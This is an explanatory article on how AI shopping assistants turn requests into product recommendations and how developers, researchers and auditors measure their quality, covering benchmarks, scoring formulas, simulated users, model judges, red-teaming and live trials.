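# Recommendation engines inside AI assistants: how they are evaluated and where they can mislead users

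## How an AI assistant arrives at a recommendation

AI assistants recommend things to buy, book, read and watch. The user describes a need in ordinary language, and the assistant replies with a few named items, reasons for each, and often a link or button for buying. General-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT do this, as do the assistants that retailers like Amazon build into their shops. The assistant's recommendation component turns the request into the short list, normally by combining a large language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to continue and answer text) with search tools and databases of goods.

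Estimates of how often people ask AI assistants for recommendations vary considerably by source. The usual starting point is *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard. According to OpenAI, the study covered 1.5 million conversations, at a time when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. Buying products accounted for 2.1% of conversations between May 2024 and June 2025, MediaPost reported. Profound, a marketing firm, puts the commercial share at 19.2% by June 2026, but its definition includes flights, mortgages and industrial contracts. The gap reflects both growth and differing definitions, but the two figures aren't enough to work out how much each contributes.

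Amazon says more than 300 million customers used its assistant in 2025. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI-referred traffic to American retail sites grew 91% from the previous year's Cyber Monday. People mostly use the assistant to choose a product and then pay for it elsewhere. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that AI agents placed only about one in 6,150 orders.

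The company that deploys an assistant is its operator, which may not be the company that made the underlying technology. For example, Tapestry, which owns the handbag brand Kate Spade, is the operator of a gift-buying assistant that runs on tools from Amazon. The operator writes the system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation and that the user normally never sees. Consumers reach an assistant through its interface, the app or website, while software developers use the API, which lets their own programs send requests to the model. The same model can give different answers through the app and the API because the app may add its own system prompt, search tools and stored memories of the user. A sponsored item is one whose seller pays the operator for promotion or for a sale.

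### What came before

Recommender systems are much older than chatbots. The row of films on a streaming service's home screen, or the strip headed "customers also bought", comes from a system that usually works from a record of what people clicked on, bought or rated, rather than from a request. In one common design, training gives every user *u* and every item *i* a list of numbers, *p_u* and *q_i*, and adjusts them until the product *p_u · q_i* is close to the ratings users gave. The system then computes that product for items the user hasn't seen and shows the items that score highest. The calculation uses no description of the items themselves. Such a system struggles with new users, who have no history, and with regular customers whose current needs are unrelated to their past clicks.

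*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts older systems, which mainly rank items by past behaviour, with shopping agents, which talk with the shopper, call a product search engine during the conversation, and explain their suggestions. The newer systems still use behavioural data, both as purchase history and for training. An older system might list twenty laptops for the shopper to compare, while an assistant might suggest three and explain why it favours one of them.

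### From request to purchase

Suppose a parent types "a light laptop under 900 euros for a student." The assistant first has to turn those nine words, plus whatever it stores about the account holder, into criteria it can search with, such as a price ceiling, a maximum weight, and a battery that lasts through a day of lectures. It also needs some idea of whether the student will write essays or run architecture software. It can ask for these details or infer them. *EComAgentBench* (2026), a test for shopping agents, focuses on this difficulty. Part of what each shopper needs is in the query, part is in a saved profile, and the rest comes out only if the agent asks follow-up questions.

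Asking questions takes time, though. *From Demo to Production*, by Mehta, Joshi and Sivashunmugam, draws on their work on video search for Amazon's Alexa+ assistant to argue that how hard a request looks to customers determines both the quality they demand and how long they will wait. Choosing a laptop probably looks harder than choosing a film, but few people will answer eight questions about a laptop. Inferring preferences is quicker but can cause different errors. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) gives an example in which ChatGPT has stored a user's interest in gaming and can consider it when the user wants a laptop. In our example, the gamer might be the parent. *ShopSimulator* (2026), which tested shopping agents in a simulated shop, found a more general version of this problem, in which the agents failed to balance the personal cues they had.

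Once the assistant has some idea of the need, it searches for candidates, the items it could recommend. They come from the open web, from a shop's own catalogue, or from product feeds, which are structured files of items, prices and stock that sellers supply to a platform. If the search misses a laptop, no later stage can recommend it. This can happen because the catalogue and the shopper use different terms, as when the parent writes "light" and the catalogue has "1.19 kg" or "ultraportable". *EComAgentBench* warns the agent in its instructions that the terms may differ. The search can also miss a laptop because its price or stock has changed since the seller last sent the data.

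*Probe-then-Plan* (2026) describes a system at the Chinese retailer JD.com that gives the model a snapshot of the shop's search results before it plans its own searches, so that it doesn't plan around goods the shop lacks. JD.com tested the system on 10% of live traffic for two weeks. Among requests handled with the new method, the rate at which users bought something rose by 4.10% and the value of sales by 2.59%; across all the traffic in the test, the gains were 0.89% and 0.57%. JD.com then deployed it fully. The gains are some evidence that the results were more useful, since people tend to buy what suits them, but both figures measure the shop's success rather than whether a product was right for the person who bought it.

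Filtering and ranking come next. A set of candidates goes in, perhaps several hundred, and a handful comes out in order. The 900-euro limit is a firm condition that ordinary software could check, while "light" is a matter of degree, which the assistant has to trade against battery life and price. Where a language model does all of this by reading product descriptions, items that break a firm condition get through. OpenAI tested its shopping research feature in November 2025 on deliberately difficult queries with many constraints, and counted the share of recommended products that met the user's requirements. It was 52%, against 37% for ordinary ChatGPT Search, according to DesignRush. So close to half of the products from the better system failed on something the user had asked for. (An easy query with one constraint would presumably go better.)

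Some engineers don't rely on the language model for every part of this work. *MACS* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that uses a knowledge graph, a database of products and the relations between them, to answer requests for a substitute or the best value. Re-ranking with the graph took a median of 207 milliseconds, compared with 2,256 for having the language model write a recommendation. The graph also gives the same result every time, whereas a language model may give a different list when the same request is repeated. Engineers can trace how the graph produced its result.

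The assistant then writes the answer from the shortlist and the data attached to it. A language model can produce a plausible but false price as fluently as a true one. Rufus, the shopping assistant in Amazon's app, addresses this with a step its engineers call hydration. Amazon Science's *The technology behind Amazon’s GenAI-powered shopping assistant, Rufus* explains that the model writes the text along with markup instructions for displaying each element, and the system fills in the data by querying Amazon's internal systems as the answer streams out. This protects the figures but does much less to prevent errors in the surrounding text, such as a claim that the keyboard is comfortable.

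In the last stage, which is still rare, the assistant buys the item. Amazon gives an example close to ours, in which a customer finds a laptop for a college student, thinks it too expensive and sets a price alert. A few days later an Echo speaker announces that the price has dropped, and the customer tells it to buy. The assistant uses the chosen item, an address and a means of payment to place the order. Mistakes now cost money, for instance when shipping takes an 889-euro laptop over the limit. They can also affect people outside the conversation. Amazon's Buy for Me feature uses an AI agent to complete purchases on other companies' websites, and Gehan and McLaughlin reported that some small retailers objected to finding their goods listed on Amazon without their permission.

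### When one model does several of these jobs

In an ordinary web shop, a search engine orders the results, the manufacturer writes the description, and a reviewer on another site gives an opinion. An AI assistant can use one language model for all three, so a single misreading can affect every step. Suppose a parent asks for a light laptop and the model takes "light" to mean "for light use". It will look for cheap, basic laptops, find some that weigh over two kilos, and accurately describe them as good for light use. If the parent then asks whether the first one is a sensible choice, the same model answers, with the misreading still in the conversation. The model also writes the reasons for its selection, so they are not an independent check, and they may not match whatever produced the ranking.

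*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a customer support assistant that originally chose an action, such as a refund, and worded the reply in one generation step. The developers found it hard to locate the source of errors such as showing the wrong item, so they split the two tasks. *Personalization Matters* (2026) reports a more direct comparison, in online shopping. One version of an assistant used four separate model calls per turn, for dialogue, recommending, reasoning and replying, and another did everything in a single call. Users gave the four-call version an overall rating of 4.60 and the single-call version 3.80. But two other four-call variants got only 3.80 and 3.40, so splitting up the work can't fully explain the difference.

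Separate calls also cost more, and many companies don't use them. In *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents*, Shazal and Koen (2026) describe what Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has seen in its work with retailers, marketplaces and travel firms. The agents in production share a simple design that consists of Claude running in a loop, a set of tools and skills it can call, and a suite of tests. The guide reports two benefits, larger shopping carts and more efficient operations for sellers.

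### ChatGPT

OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* describes how ChatGPT picks products when a question suggests that the user wants to buy something. ChatGPT uses data such as prices and descriptions from sellers and other providers, OpenAI's own safety and product policies, and answers that the model generated before it considered any new search results. Because of those earlier answers, what the model learned in training can shape the list before it searches current listings, which would seem to help a laptop that people wrote about a lot two years ago. The weight of each factor depends on the request, so price counts for more if the user names a budget.

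ChatGPT also writes labels for some products. OpenAI explains that "budget-friendly" might reflect reviewers often mentioning good value, rather than the lowest price on the market. The price in the first answer typically comes from the first merchant listed, which may not be the cheapest.

Choosing the merchant is a second recommendation, which the user sees after selecting a product. In spring 2025, outside data providers mostly determined the order of merchants, and PPC Land noted that ChatGPT did not rank them by price or shipping terms. OpenAI now lists availability, price, quality and whether the merchant is the maker or main seller of the item as ranking factors. More of the data also comes directly from shops. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) names Target, Best Buy, Wayfair and other large chains that had connected their catalogues by March 2026, and products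 from Shopify shops are included without any work by the merchant. By September, *ChatGPT Shopping Results Lean Hard On Product Feeds* (Southern, 2026) reported that more of ChatGPT's picks came from sources with this kind of product feed.

For harder choices, ChatGPT has a shopping research feature, which OpenAI launched in November 2025. It runs on a version of GPT-5 mini with extra training for shopping. The feature asks about budget, features and who the item is for, then reads retail sites for a few minutes. During the search, the user can mark suggestions "Not interested" or "More like this", and the search adapts. Users mostly pay outside ChatGPT. OpenAI had tried a checkout inside ChatGPT, found it too inflexible, and in March 2026 let merchants go back to their own. People buying from Shopify merchants, for example, check out on the merchant's online store.

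ChatGPT carries advertising, which OpenAI keeps separate from product results. OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* states that these results are not ads. An earlier version also ruled out influence from "any OpenAI partnerships", but the current version omits that phrase.

### Amazon's assistant

Amazon, by contrast, runs both the assistant and the shop. It built its assistant, Rufus, around a custom language model trained mainly on the Amazon catalogue, customer reviews and the questions and answers that customers post about products. Before replying, the model retrieves passages from those same sources, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Amazon also uses customers' likes and dislikes of the answers to train the model further. The assistant now also draws on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Amazon's Nova models. In May 2026 Amazon renamed it Alexa for Shopping.

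When the assistant was renamed, it also gained access to much more personal information. Amazon now shares what a customer tells an Echo speaker at home with its shop, and the customer's purchases with the speaker. In one of Amazon's examples, a customer types in a dishwasher error code, and the assistant already has the brand from an earlier conversation about detergent. For the student's laptop, this could save several questions, since Amazon may well have a record of the last laptop the family bought and what they paid. The customer can ask the assistant what it has stored and correct it. The assistant can also search other stores on the web, though it starts with Amazon's own catalogue.

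### An agent that learns from purchases

Companies seldom explain how they train the ranking, but a paper by Zhang and colleagues at Renmin University and JD.com gives an example. They train a shopping agent in two phases on logs of real conversations.

The first phase uses only sessions that ended in a purchase. The agent sees the conversation, the user's profile and the candidates, and produces a ranked list. Its reward is NDCG@10, a standard ranking score. With a single target item, the score is 1/log₂(*r* + 1), where *r* is the position at which the agent ranked the product the shopper bought, or zero if that product isn't in the top ten. First place scores 1, second 0.63, third 0.5 and tenth 0.29. A reply in the wrong format, or with an invalid product identifier, scores −1. Training strengthens the behaviour that led to higher rewards. Zhang and colleagues treat the purchase as a reliable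 sign that the agent met the user's needs. This seems too generous, because the agent gets the full reward for ranking first a laptop that the student returned after a week, and nothing for a better one that the student was never shown.

Their second phase partly makes up for this by using what shoppers type next. A language model sorts the reactions in the logs. Some shoppers point out that the agent ignored a requirement, some supply one it could have inferred, some reject the suggestion without saying why, and some reveal a preference by comparing two products. If a shopper changes the subject or gives up, the method discards the turn as uninformative. A second copy of the agent's model then acts as a teacher and is given the shopper's reaction, while the agent gets only the information it would have had at the time. The agent writes a reply, and for each of the reply's *N* tokens (words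 or pieces of words), the training compares the probabilities that the agent and the teacher assign, *p_s* and *p_t*. It then adjusts the agent to reduce the average difference, (1/*N*) Σ KL(*p_s* ‖ *p_t*), where KL is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the shopper's next message was "too heavy", the agent learns to reply more like it would have if it had already read that message.

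## Testing recommendations against what the user needs

Developers usually test a recommendation component before release on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of requests with a method for marking the answers. The simplest methods mark each product in an answer right or wrong and ignore the surrounding text. Others mark the whole reply or a whole conversation.

### Scoring a list of products

Suppose a shop stocks four laptops that meet all of the parent's conditions. The assistant recommends five laptops, but only those at ranks 2 and 4 meet the conditions. Precision is the share of recommended items that are correct, here 2/5 or 0.40. Recall is the share of correct items that the assistant recommended, here 2/4 or 0.50. It's easy to do well on one by giving up the other. An assistant would have perfect recall if it listed every laptop in the shop, and perfect precision if it recommended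 only one laptop and it was correct. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is low if either is low. Here it is 0.40/0.90, or 0.44.

These three scores take no account of order, unlike NDCG, which Zhang and colleagues used as a training reward. When there are several correct items, NDCG adds up 1/log₂(*r* + 1) for the rank *r* of each one in the list, then divides by the total for the best possible list. The best list here would have the four correct laptops in the first four places:

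(1/log₂3 + 1/log₂5) / (1 + 1/log₂3 + 1/log₂4 + 1/log₂5) = 1.06/2.56 ≈ 0.41

If the assistant moved the same two laptops to the top, NDCG would rise to 0.64 and the other scores would not change. A parent buying one laptop has little use for all four, so precision and rank probably matter more to them than recall. The 52% that OpenAI reported for its shopping research feature was in effect a precision score.

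All of these scores depend on knowing which products are correct. Software can work that out for a shop's own catalogue if the conditions are things like price and weight, but on the open web it takes a great deal of labour. *ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from ByteDance that took 35 experts more than 1,000 hours and 15 annotators more than 3,000. It has 145 questions covering 558 scenarios. For a question about a gaming mouse, the search turned up 34 candidates, and only three met every requirement. The team dropped questions with more than ten correct products and questions that most of the tested agents got right. The remaining questions are harder than ordinary shopping, so a low score doesn't mean that an assistant fails that often in daily use.

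The best ordinary model on this benchmark, GPT-5.2, had an F1 of 17.8%, compared with 30.0% for human experts. The "deep research" products from OpenAI and Google, which browse for longer, both reached about 22.5%. GPT-5.2 found slightly more of the correct products than the experts did (recall of 26.0% against 24.6%), but its precision was 13.5% against their 38.5%. It recommended about six wrong products for every right one, while the experts recommended fewer than two. Without search, the models' recall was between 1% and 3%.

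Surprisingly, six in ten of the experts' own picks were not on the reference list, so either experts make many mistakes or the list omits suitable products. *ShoppingComp* also reports a measure that doesn't use the list, the share of requirements that each recommended product meets. Experts scored 68% and GPT-5.2 scored 52%. The model still did worse than the experts, but many of its wrong picks were partly suitable.

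### Marking against a rubric

To count requirements this way, evaluators need a rubric, which is a list of criteria for marking answers, usually written by experts. A rubric can cover things that a list of correct products can't, such as whether the assistant explained a trade-off.

Criteria are easy to write badly. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), which tests agents on filling a basket within a budget, gives an example in which one criterion requires a phone and another requires a phone case. An answer can pass both with a case that doesn't fit. The benchmark's instructions call for one checkable constraint per criterion. Also according to the instructions, the sample basket shows only that the task is solvable. An agent may find a completely different basket that is just as good, so the criteria have to work for any valid one.

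Benchmark designers also have to decide how much a single failure should count. *MMShopBench* (2026) fails a product if it violates any mandatory requirement, or if the evidence isn't enough to verify one. This rule is clearly right for a charger with the wrong plug, but harsh on a laptop that weighs 20 grams more than the shopper asked for. Treating both the same way will understate how useful some of the answers were.

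### Needs that the shopper hasn't stated

The parent's request mentions a price, a rough weight and a student. A list of correct laptops based only on those facts would include a laptop even if it couldn't run the student's architecture software. *EComAgentBench* measures how well agents identify needs like this one. Its 662 tasks have about ten requirements each. Roughly 60% of the requirements are in the query, 20% are in the shopper's profile, and 20% are available only by asking. The developers fixed every requirement and its source in code before a language model wrote any text, so they can trace a failure to the requirement the agent missed.

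Of the seven models tested in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 57.1% of tasks correct. GPT-5.4 got 47.0%, and the weakest, a small Qwen model, got 19.5%. Every model did worse on hidden requirements than on visible ones. GPT-5.4 met 88% of the requirements stated in the query but only about 70% of those it had to find in the profile or by asking the user a question. Almost all the models opened the profile, so they mostly had trouble using the information rather than getting it.

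Models had more difficulty with requirements that the query only hinted at (such as "for a student") than with plainly stated ones. Their average accuracy fell from 51.8% on tasks with at most one such hint to 27.2% on tasks with three or more, whereas extra explicit requirements had no such effect. Asking questions early did not solve the problem. GPT-5.4 asked the user questions in every task, usually straight away, while Opus searched heavily first and asked in a small minority of tasks, yet they did about equally well on the requirements that only a question could reveal.

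Reviews were another weak point. Some requirements concern buyers' experience with a product, such as whether a phone charges on the stand both upright and lying flat, and the models met between 34% and 67% of these. Usually, the agent failed because it never found the relevant review. In 104 failures, the agent had retrieved some review text for its chosen product, but the text contained the evidence it needed in only 28 of them.

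### Reasons, warnings and good advice

An assistant also gives reasons for its recommendations, and a shopper may rely on them more than on the order of the list. *ShoppingComp* measures their "rationale validity", the share of explanations that a language model judges to be factually correct and logically sound. It checks an explanation for every requirement and every recommended product. GPT-5.2 scored 91.7% and the experts scored 91.0%, even though the products GPT-5.2 recommended met about half of the requirements. The model may have accurately described a product's failings and recommended it anyway, or the scoring may have been lenient. Either way, a high score for explanations was poor evidence that the recommended products met the requirements.

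Safety scores were much worse. In 48 of the questions, experts hid a hazard that the shopper seems unaware of, like putting a metal container in an oven's microwave mode. An answer passes if it recognises the danger and gives a warning or a safer alternative. GPT-4o, from 2024, passed 12.5% of the time and GPT-5.2 passed 35%, compared with 60% for annotators without the experts' specialist knowledge and 77% for the experts. These failures would not affect precision or recall, because a product can meet every stated requirement and still be dangerous when used as the shopper intends.

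*Shopping Reasoning Bench* (Fan, Min and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of expert criteria for shopping advice. Retail experts wrote 525 "missions" and 10,863 yes-or-no criteria, weighted by importance. Of the missions, 293 are conversations with several turns. Nine GPT, Claude and Gemini models scored between 57% and 77% in June 2026. In the longer missions, they scored 13 to 29 points lower on optional criteria, which reward advice beyond the basics, than on required ones. Their scores dropped by 4 to 18 points as conversations went on.

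Newer models have mostly closed the gap on the required part, at least in one test. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARTBench*, published results in November for models that included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Their 169 cases come from real shopping conversations and keep the dates of messages, because needs expire. A shopper who wanted a gift for a birthday last week may no longer want it. The 1,328 criteria fall into three groups, for required behaviour, excellent advice and safety. These are the average pass rates over three runs for the seven commercial models:

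| Model | Required behaviour | Excellent advice | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.9% | 29.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.4% | 37.2% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 91.0% | 36.3% | 95.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 89.3% | 37.2% | 91.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 39.8% | 91.1% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 88.8% | 26.4% | 82.2% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 87.0% | 32.9% | 95.6% |

The high scores in the first column aren't comparable with those from *ShoppingComp*. *ShoppingComp* required models to find products on the web, whereas here the researchers gave them the relevant product records and four principles of good advice, so the models only had to write the reply. The safety criteria differ too, so the jump from 35% to above 90% doesn't show that newer models would spot the hidden hazards.

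In 31% of the failures on required behaviour, the model claimed something about a product that the records didn't support. In another 22%, it turned a true fact into an unjustified promise about the shopper. For example, an assistant might read that a laptop weighs 1.19 kg and assure a parent that the student will happily carry it all day. When a shopper moved on to a different purchase, 24.5% of replies mixed up whom the purchase was for, what they needed or when they needed it. Among replies that passed every check on needs and evidence, 13% still recommended something that wouldn't work as a plan.

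The low scores for excellent advice are harder to interpret. GPT-6.1 Sol was best at required behaviour and second-worst of the seven at excellent advice, so the two columns do measure different things. But Dai and colleagues, several of whom work for the Chinese shopping and social media company Xiaohongshu, had experts derive the principles behind the criteria from outstanding replies that had led to completed orders. This excluded any reply that rightly talked a customer out of buying.

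### Simulated users

A benchmark with fixed conversations can't test how an assistant's question changes what the shopper says next. Hiring people to hold thousands of conversations is slow and expensive, so developers often use a program, usually a language model, to play the shopper. This program is called a simulated user.

Yang, Mao and colleagues (2026) describe a typical test in *RealWorldShop*, built on 3.28 million products from a large online shop. They write a customer profile, such as an impatient person on a tight budget who lives in a small flat, and a plan for the conversation. The customer first asks for "something useful for my kitchen", later reveals that counter space is limited, rejects an appliance that is too big, changes the budget, and finally wants a set of items that go together. A language model, Kimi K2.6, receives the full profile and plan and plays the customer.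 The assistant under test sees only what the customer types and part of the profile. The two take turns until they reach a purchase decision, the customer gives up, or the assistant has replied 30 times. Another model then marks the conversation.

The marking in September 2026 scored each aspect of a reply, and each aspect of the whole conversation, from 0 to 2. GPT-5, the best of seven general models, averaged 1.45 for individual replies and 1.20 for whole conversations, and 71% of its conversations ended in a well-founded purchase decision. All seven models scored lower on conversations than on replies, though part of that difference could come from the different criteria used at each level. A more informative comparison is between conversations where the simulated customer gave up, in which assistants averaged 0.23 for keeping track of what the customer had said, and other conversations,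 in which they averaged 0.98. Their scores for asking clarifying questions differed much less (1.25 against 1.43). Yang and colleagues also built an agent that keeps an explicit record of the customer's needs and checks its recommendations against that record. It succeeded in 82% of conversations.

Whether these results carry over to real customers depends on how closely the simulated ones resemble them. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a widely used test in which an agent handles customer service for an airline and a shop. In the study, 451 people and 31 language models played the customer from the same instructions, and the agent was always GPT-5.2. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in as many as 77.8% with simulated customers.

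The simulated users were easier to serve than real people. They tended to give a full name, an email address and an order number at the start, where a person might write "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah." Short messages made up 29% of what people wrote and 1% of what GPT-4o wrote when it played the customer. GPT-4o was polite in about half of its messages, and people in about 15%. When something went wrong, the models politely tried another approach, while some people complained. If a simulated customer volunteers everything, a test of a shopping assistant leaves out the difficulty that *EComAgentBench* found hardest.

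More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers, and four models trained specifically for the role did no better. The agent succeeded less often with these four than with people, probably because they were bad at following the task instructions. In a small trial, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini about the differences they had found and asked it to behave more like a person. Some of its behaviors improved, but overall it resembled people less.

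Simulated users also match some groups of people better than others. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran shop tasks from the same test with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with GPT-4o as the agent. They chose 18 tasks so that the agent's success with a simulated user ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, which makes the simulated average 50%. With American participants the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. That looks close, but it conceals errors in opposite directions. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated user, it succeeded with 31% of people, and on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it managed 39%. (Some of this is to be expected, since a task picked because it failed five times out of five will tend to go better on another try.)

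Among Americans, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap was widest for people over 55, at 52.1% and 33.4%. The simulated user was also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with an average error of 20 percentage points, against 12 for speakers of Standard American English. A company that tested only with simulated users wouldn't have seen this difference. The agent's success rate also depended on which model played the customer. On the full set of 115 shop tasks, it was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

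Customer service differs from shopping advice, and the people in both studies were acting out a task rather than meeting a need of their own. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) comes closer to real shopping. It had people shop with Amazon's Rufus, then gave language models those people's characteristics and the same tasks. The models reproduced the broad structure of the conversations but missed some of the nuance in how people decided. Mansour (2025), in *PAARS*, likewise found that personas made simulated shoppers more like real ones as a group, though a gap remained.

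*EComAgentBench* uses a script instead of simulated users. Each hidden requirement has a list of trigger words and a fixed answer, so the same question always gets the same reply. In an audit of 651 questions that correctly targeted a hidden requirement, 24 failed to trigger the right answer. The script makes the test repeatable, but it can't show how an assistant handles customers who lose patience or change their minds.

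### Language models as judges

Marking 10,863 criteria by hand for each of nine models would require nearly 100,000 decisions. Most benchmarks therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. In *CARTBench*, the judge receives the conversation, the product records, the reply and the rubric, which the assistant under test does not receive. For each criterion, the judge returns a label (pass, fail, unresolved or not applicable), a quotation from the reply and a reason. Software then divides the number of passes by the total number of passes and failures.

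Researchers check a judge by having people mark some of the same answers. The rate of agreement varies with what the judge has to decide:

- In *ShoppingComp*, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to look up on the web whether a product met a requirement, and it agreed with people on 81% of those decisions.
- In *RealWorldShop*, GPT-5.5 gave exactly the same score as people in 88% to 97% of cases, depending on the criterion, over 150 conversations.
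- In *CARTBench*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had all the evidence in front of it, and an expert agreed with 99.7% of its 13,280 labels.

The last figure is based on one expert's blinded review of the judge's work. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was also one of the models being tested, though the published scores use labels the expert confirmed.

Language models sometimes favour answers from models in their own family, so Tou and colleagues tested for this by having three judges mark the same answers. GPT-5's recommendations met 48.7% of requirements with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, 36.6% with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 49.6% with GPT-5 itself. All three judges ranked the three models being compared in the same order, with Gemini 2.5 Pro first. The ranking therefore seems fairly reliable, but the percentages depend heavily on the judge, so scores from benchmarks that use different judges are not comparable.

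A benchmark can also rely less on a judge. *EComAgentBench* builds each task around one product, and software can check whether the agent recommended it. If the agent recommends a different product, the answer still counts as correct if a judge finds that the product meets every criterion. Only 4.5% of correct answers depended on the judge. But because each task has to start from a known product, this method suits a search for a wireless charger better than an open question about what to give a grandfather.

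Model judges are least reliable when rating how a conversation felt to the customer. Zhou and colleagues asked the participants to rate the agent on short scales after each task, and had GPT-5.1 rate the same conversations. GPT-5.1's ratings were 1.11 points higher than the participants' for how human-like the agent was, and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use it again. Its ratings for task success were slightly lower than theirs.

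Replacing the judge with a fixed rule didn't solve the problem. Under τ-bench's rule, a conversation passes if the shop's or airline's database ends up in exactly the expected state. Participants considered 71% of the failed conversations successful, and 33% of the passing ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. Participants may have been mistaken in some of these cases, because a customer can't see whether the right order was changed. Other disagreements arose because more than one outcome was acceptable, or because the agent correctly refused a request that the company's policy ruled out.

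### Human red-teaming

Benchmarks score answers to questions written in advance. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make the system fail any way they can. With shopping assistants, it's often hard to say what counts as a failure, because that can depend on an item's condition, the marketplace's rules or how the buyer plans to use the item. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) mentions mushroom foraging guides on Amazon, apparently written by AI, that told readers to identify mushrooms by smell or taste. An assistant that recommended one of these to a beginner could get the topic, price and delivery date right and still endanger the buyer.

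Park and colleagues, together with eBay staff, had 71 people try to provoke failures in shopping assistants, both with and without help from AI agents. One agent suggested things to try, another flagged possible failures in the replies, and a third drafted a report. An average of 4.0% of attacks succeeded without help and 14.2% with it. These rates describe how efficiently the testers found problems, so they can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary shopper would run into one.

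With the agent's help, testers tried a wider range of attacks, but its suggestions also influenced what they tried afterwards, and sometimes narrowed it. They often accepted the agent's verdict on whether a reply was harmful, and its draft report, with few changes. This weakens the case for including people, since they were there to provide a human judgement of harm. It's also a reason for some caution about any study in which a person confirms labels that a model has already produced. Four specialists in responsible AI looked at the results and wanted to know which areas the testers had covered, and whether they could repeat a successful attack after a fix.

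### Live trials

Once an assistant is good enough to show to customers, companies test changes to it in live trials, also called A/B tests. Some customers get the old version and others the new one, and the company compares what they do. In *SimGym*, Castelo, Zanjani Foumani and colleagues at Shopify (2026) call these trials the gold standard for changes to online shops. But they also say that a trial normally takes weeks, and that if the new version is bad, real customers are stuck with it in the meantime.

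The usual measures are the share of visitors who click on a product, put something in the basket or buy, and how much they spend. JD.com's two-week trial of its search planner, for example, reported purchases and the value of sales. Unlike results from simulated users, these figures come from real people with real needs. But they can rise for reasons other than better advice. Clicks may increase because the answer was vague and shoppers had to open every product to check its weight. The value of sales rises if the assistant persuades the parent to spend 889 euros when a 600-euro laptop would have done, and falls if it correctly advises them to keep the laptop they have.

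Returns come closer to measuring regret. A high return rate is good evidence that something went wrong with the advice, the product or the delivery, but a low one is less informative because people keep things they regret buying when the sum is small or the return is a nuisance. Returns also don't show whether the assistant failed to mention a better laptop that was available. To find that out, a company would have to ask buyers some weeks later, or have an expert compare what they bought with what they could have bought. Dai and colleagues don't score purchase outcomes, and they name the longer cycle of purchase, return and replacement as a subject for further work.

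Shopify's researchers have tried to replace some live trials with simulated buyers. They took 20 shops that had changed their design and sent 600 simulated buyers through the old and new versions. The buyers' habits came from each shop's traffic data. In 69% of cases, the simulation correctly predicted whether real customers would add items to the basket more or less often after the change. Random guessing would be right about half the time, and with only 20 shops, it would get 14 or more right about 6% of the time. Simulated buyers with a shopping goal but no shop-specific habits were right only 52% of the time. The experiment tested page design, not recommendations, and even a perfect simulation would predict only what people put in their baskets.

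An agent that buys for a user can also complete a purchase without getting a good deal. Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* has agents negotiate marketplace purchases for a user and scores them partly on how much of the available value they obtain for that user. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models completed almost all of their tasks but often accepted a considerably worse deal than the user could have had.

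## Auditing the assistants that consumers use

A company testing its own assistant can read the logs and control the settings. Regulators, journalists, consumer organisations and most academics can't, so they audit the assistant from outside by sending it requests and recording its responses. They don't see the system prompt or the candidates that the assistant rejected, but their audits can show what consumers get if they access the assistant the same way consumers do.

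*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) audited shopping advice from ChatGPT, Google's chatbot Gemini and AI Overviews, the summaries Google puts above some search results. The researchers chose these for their market share and because the EU's rules for very large search engines, which include independent audits, have also covered ChatGPT since August 2026.

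### Real questions, asked three times

The ConsumerQ dataset takes its questions from two public collections of real chatbot conversations, whereas most earlier studies of models as shopping assistants used questions that researchers had made up. A small language model flagged 3,432 messages that seemed to ask what to buy or use. The team used 593 of them to settle the criteria, then three annotators reviewed the other 2,839 and confirmed the 2,528 that make up the dataset. These cover software, services and travel as well as goods. People interested in technology are over-represented in both collections, and the filter probably missed some requests, so ConsumerQ is a guide to how people word these questions but not to how often they ask them.

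For the audit, the team picked 117 questions about physical products, leaving out any that were very specific or mentioned a place. Most were about as long as the parent's request for a laptop. The team sent each question three times, usually about two hours apart, to the interface and the API of both ChatGPT and Gemini, and to Google Search. Of 1,755 requests, 1,536 produced a response. Nearly all the missing responses were from Google Search, where the team could recover an overview for only 134 of 351 searches.

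The software that sent the questions to ChatGPT and Gemini opened a new browser profile each time, stayed logged out, and used home internet connections in the Netherlands. This kept stored memories and past conversations from influencing the answers. The results therefore don't cover logged-in customers whose assistant has a record of what the family bought last year. Those customers might get more stable answers. The questions were mostly in English, and all the answers came from one country in early September 2026.

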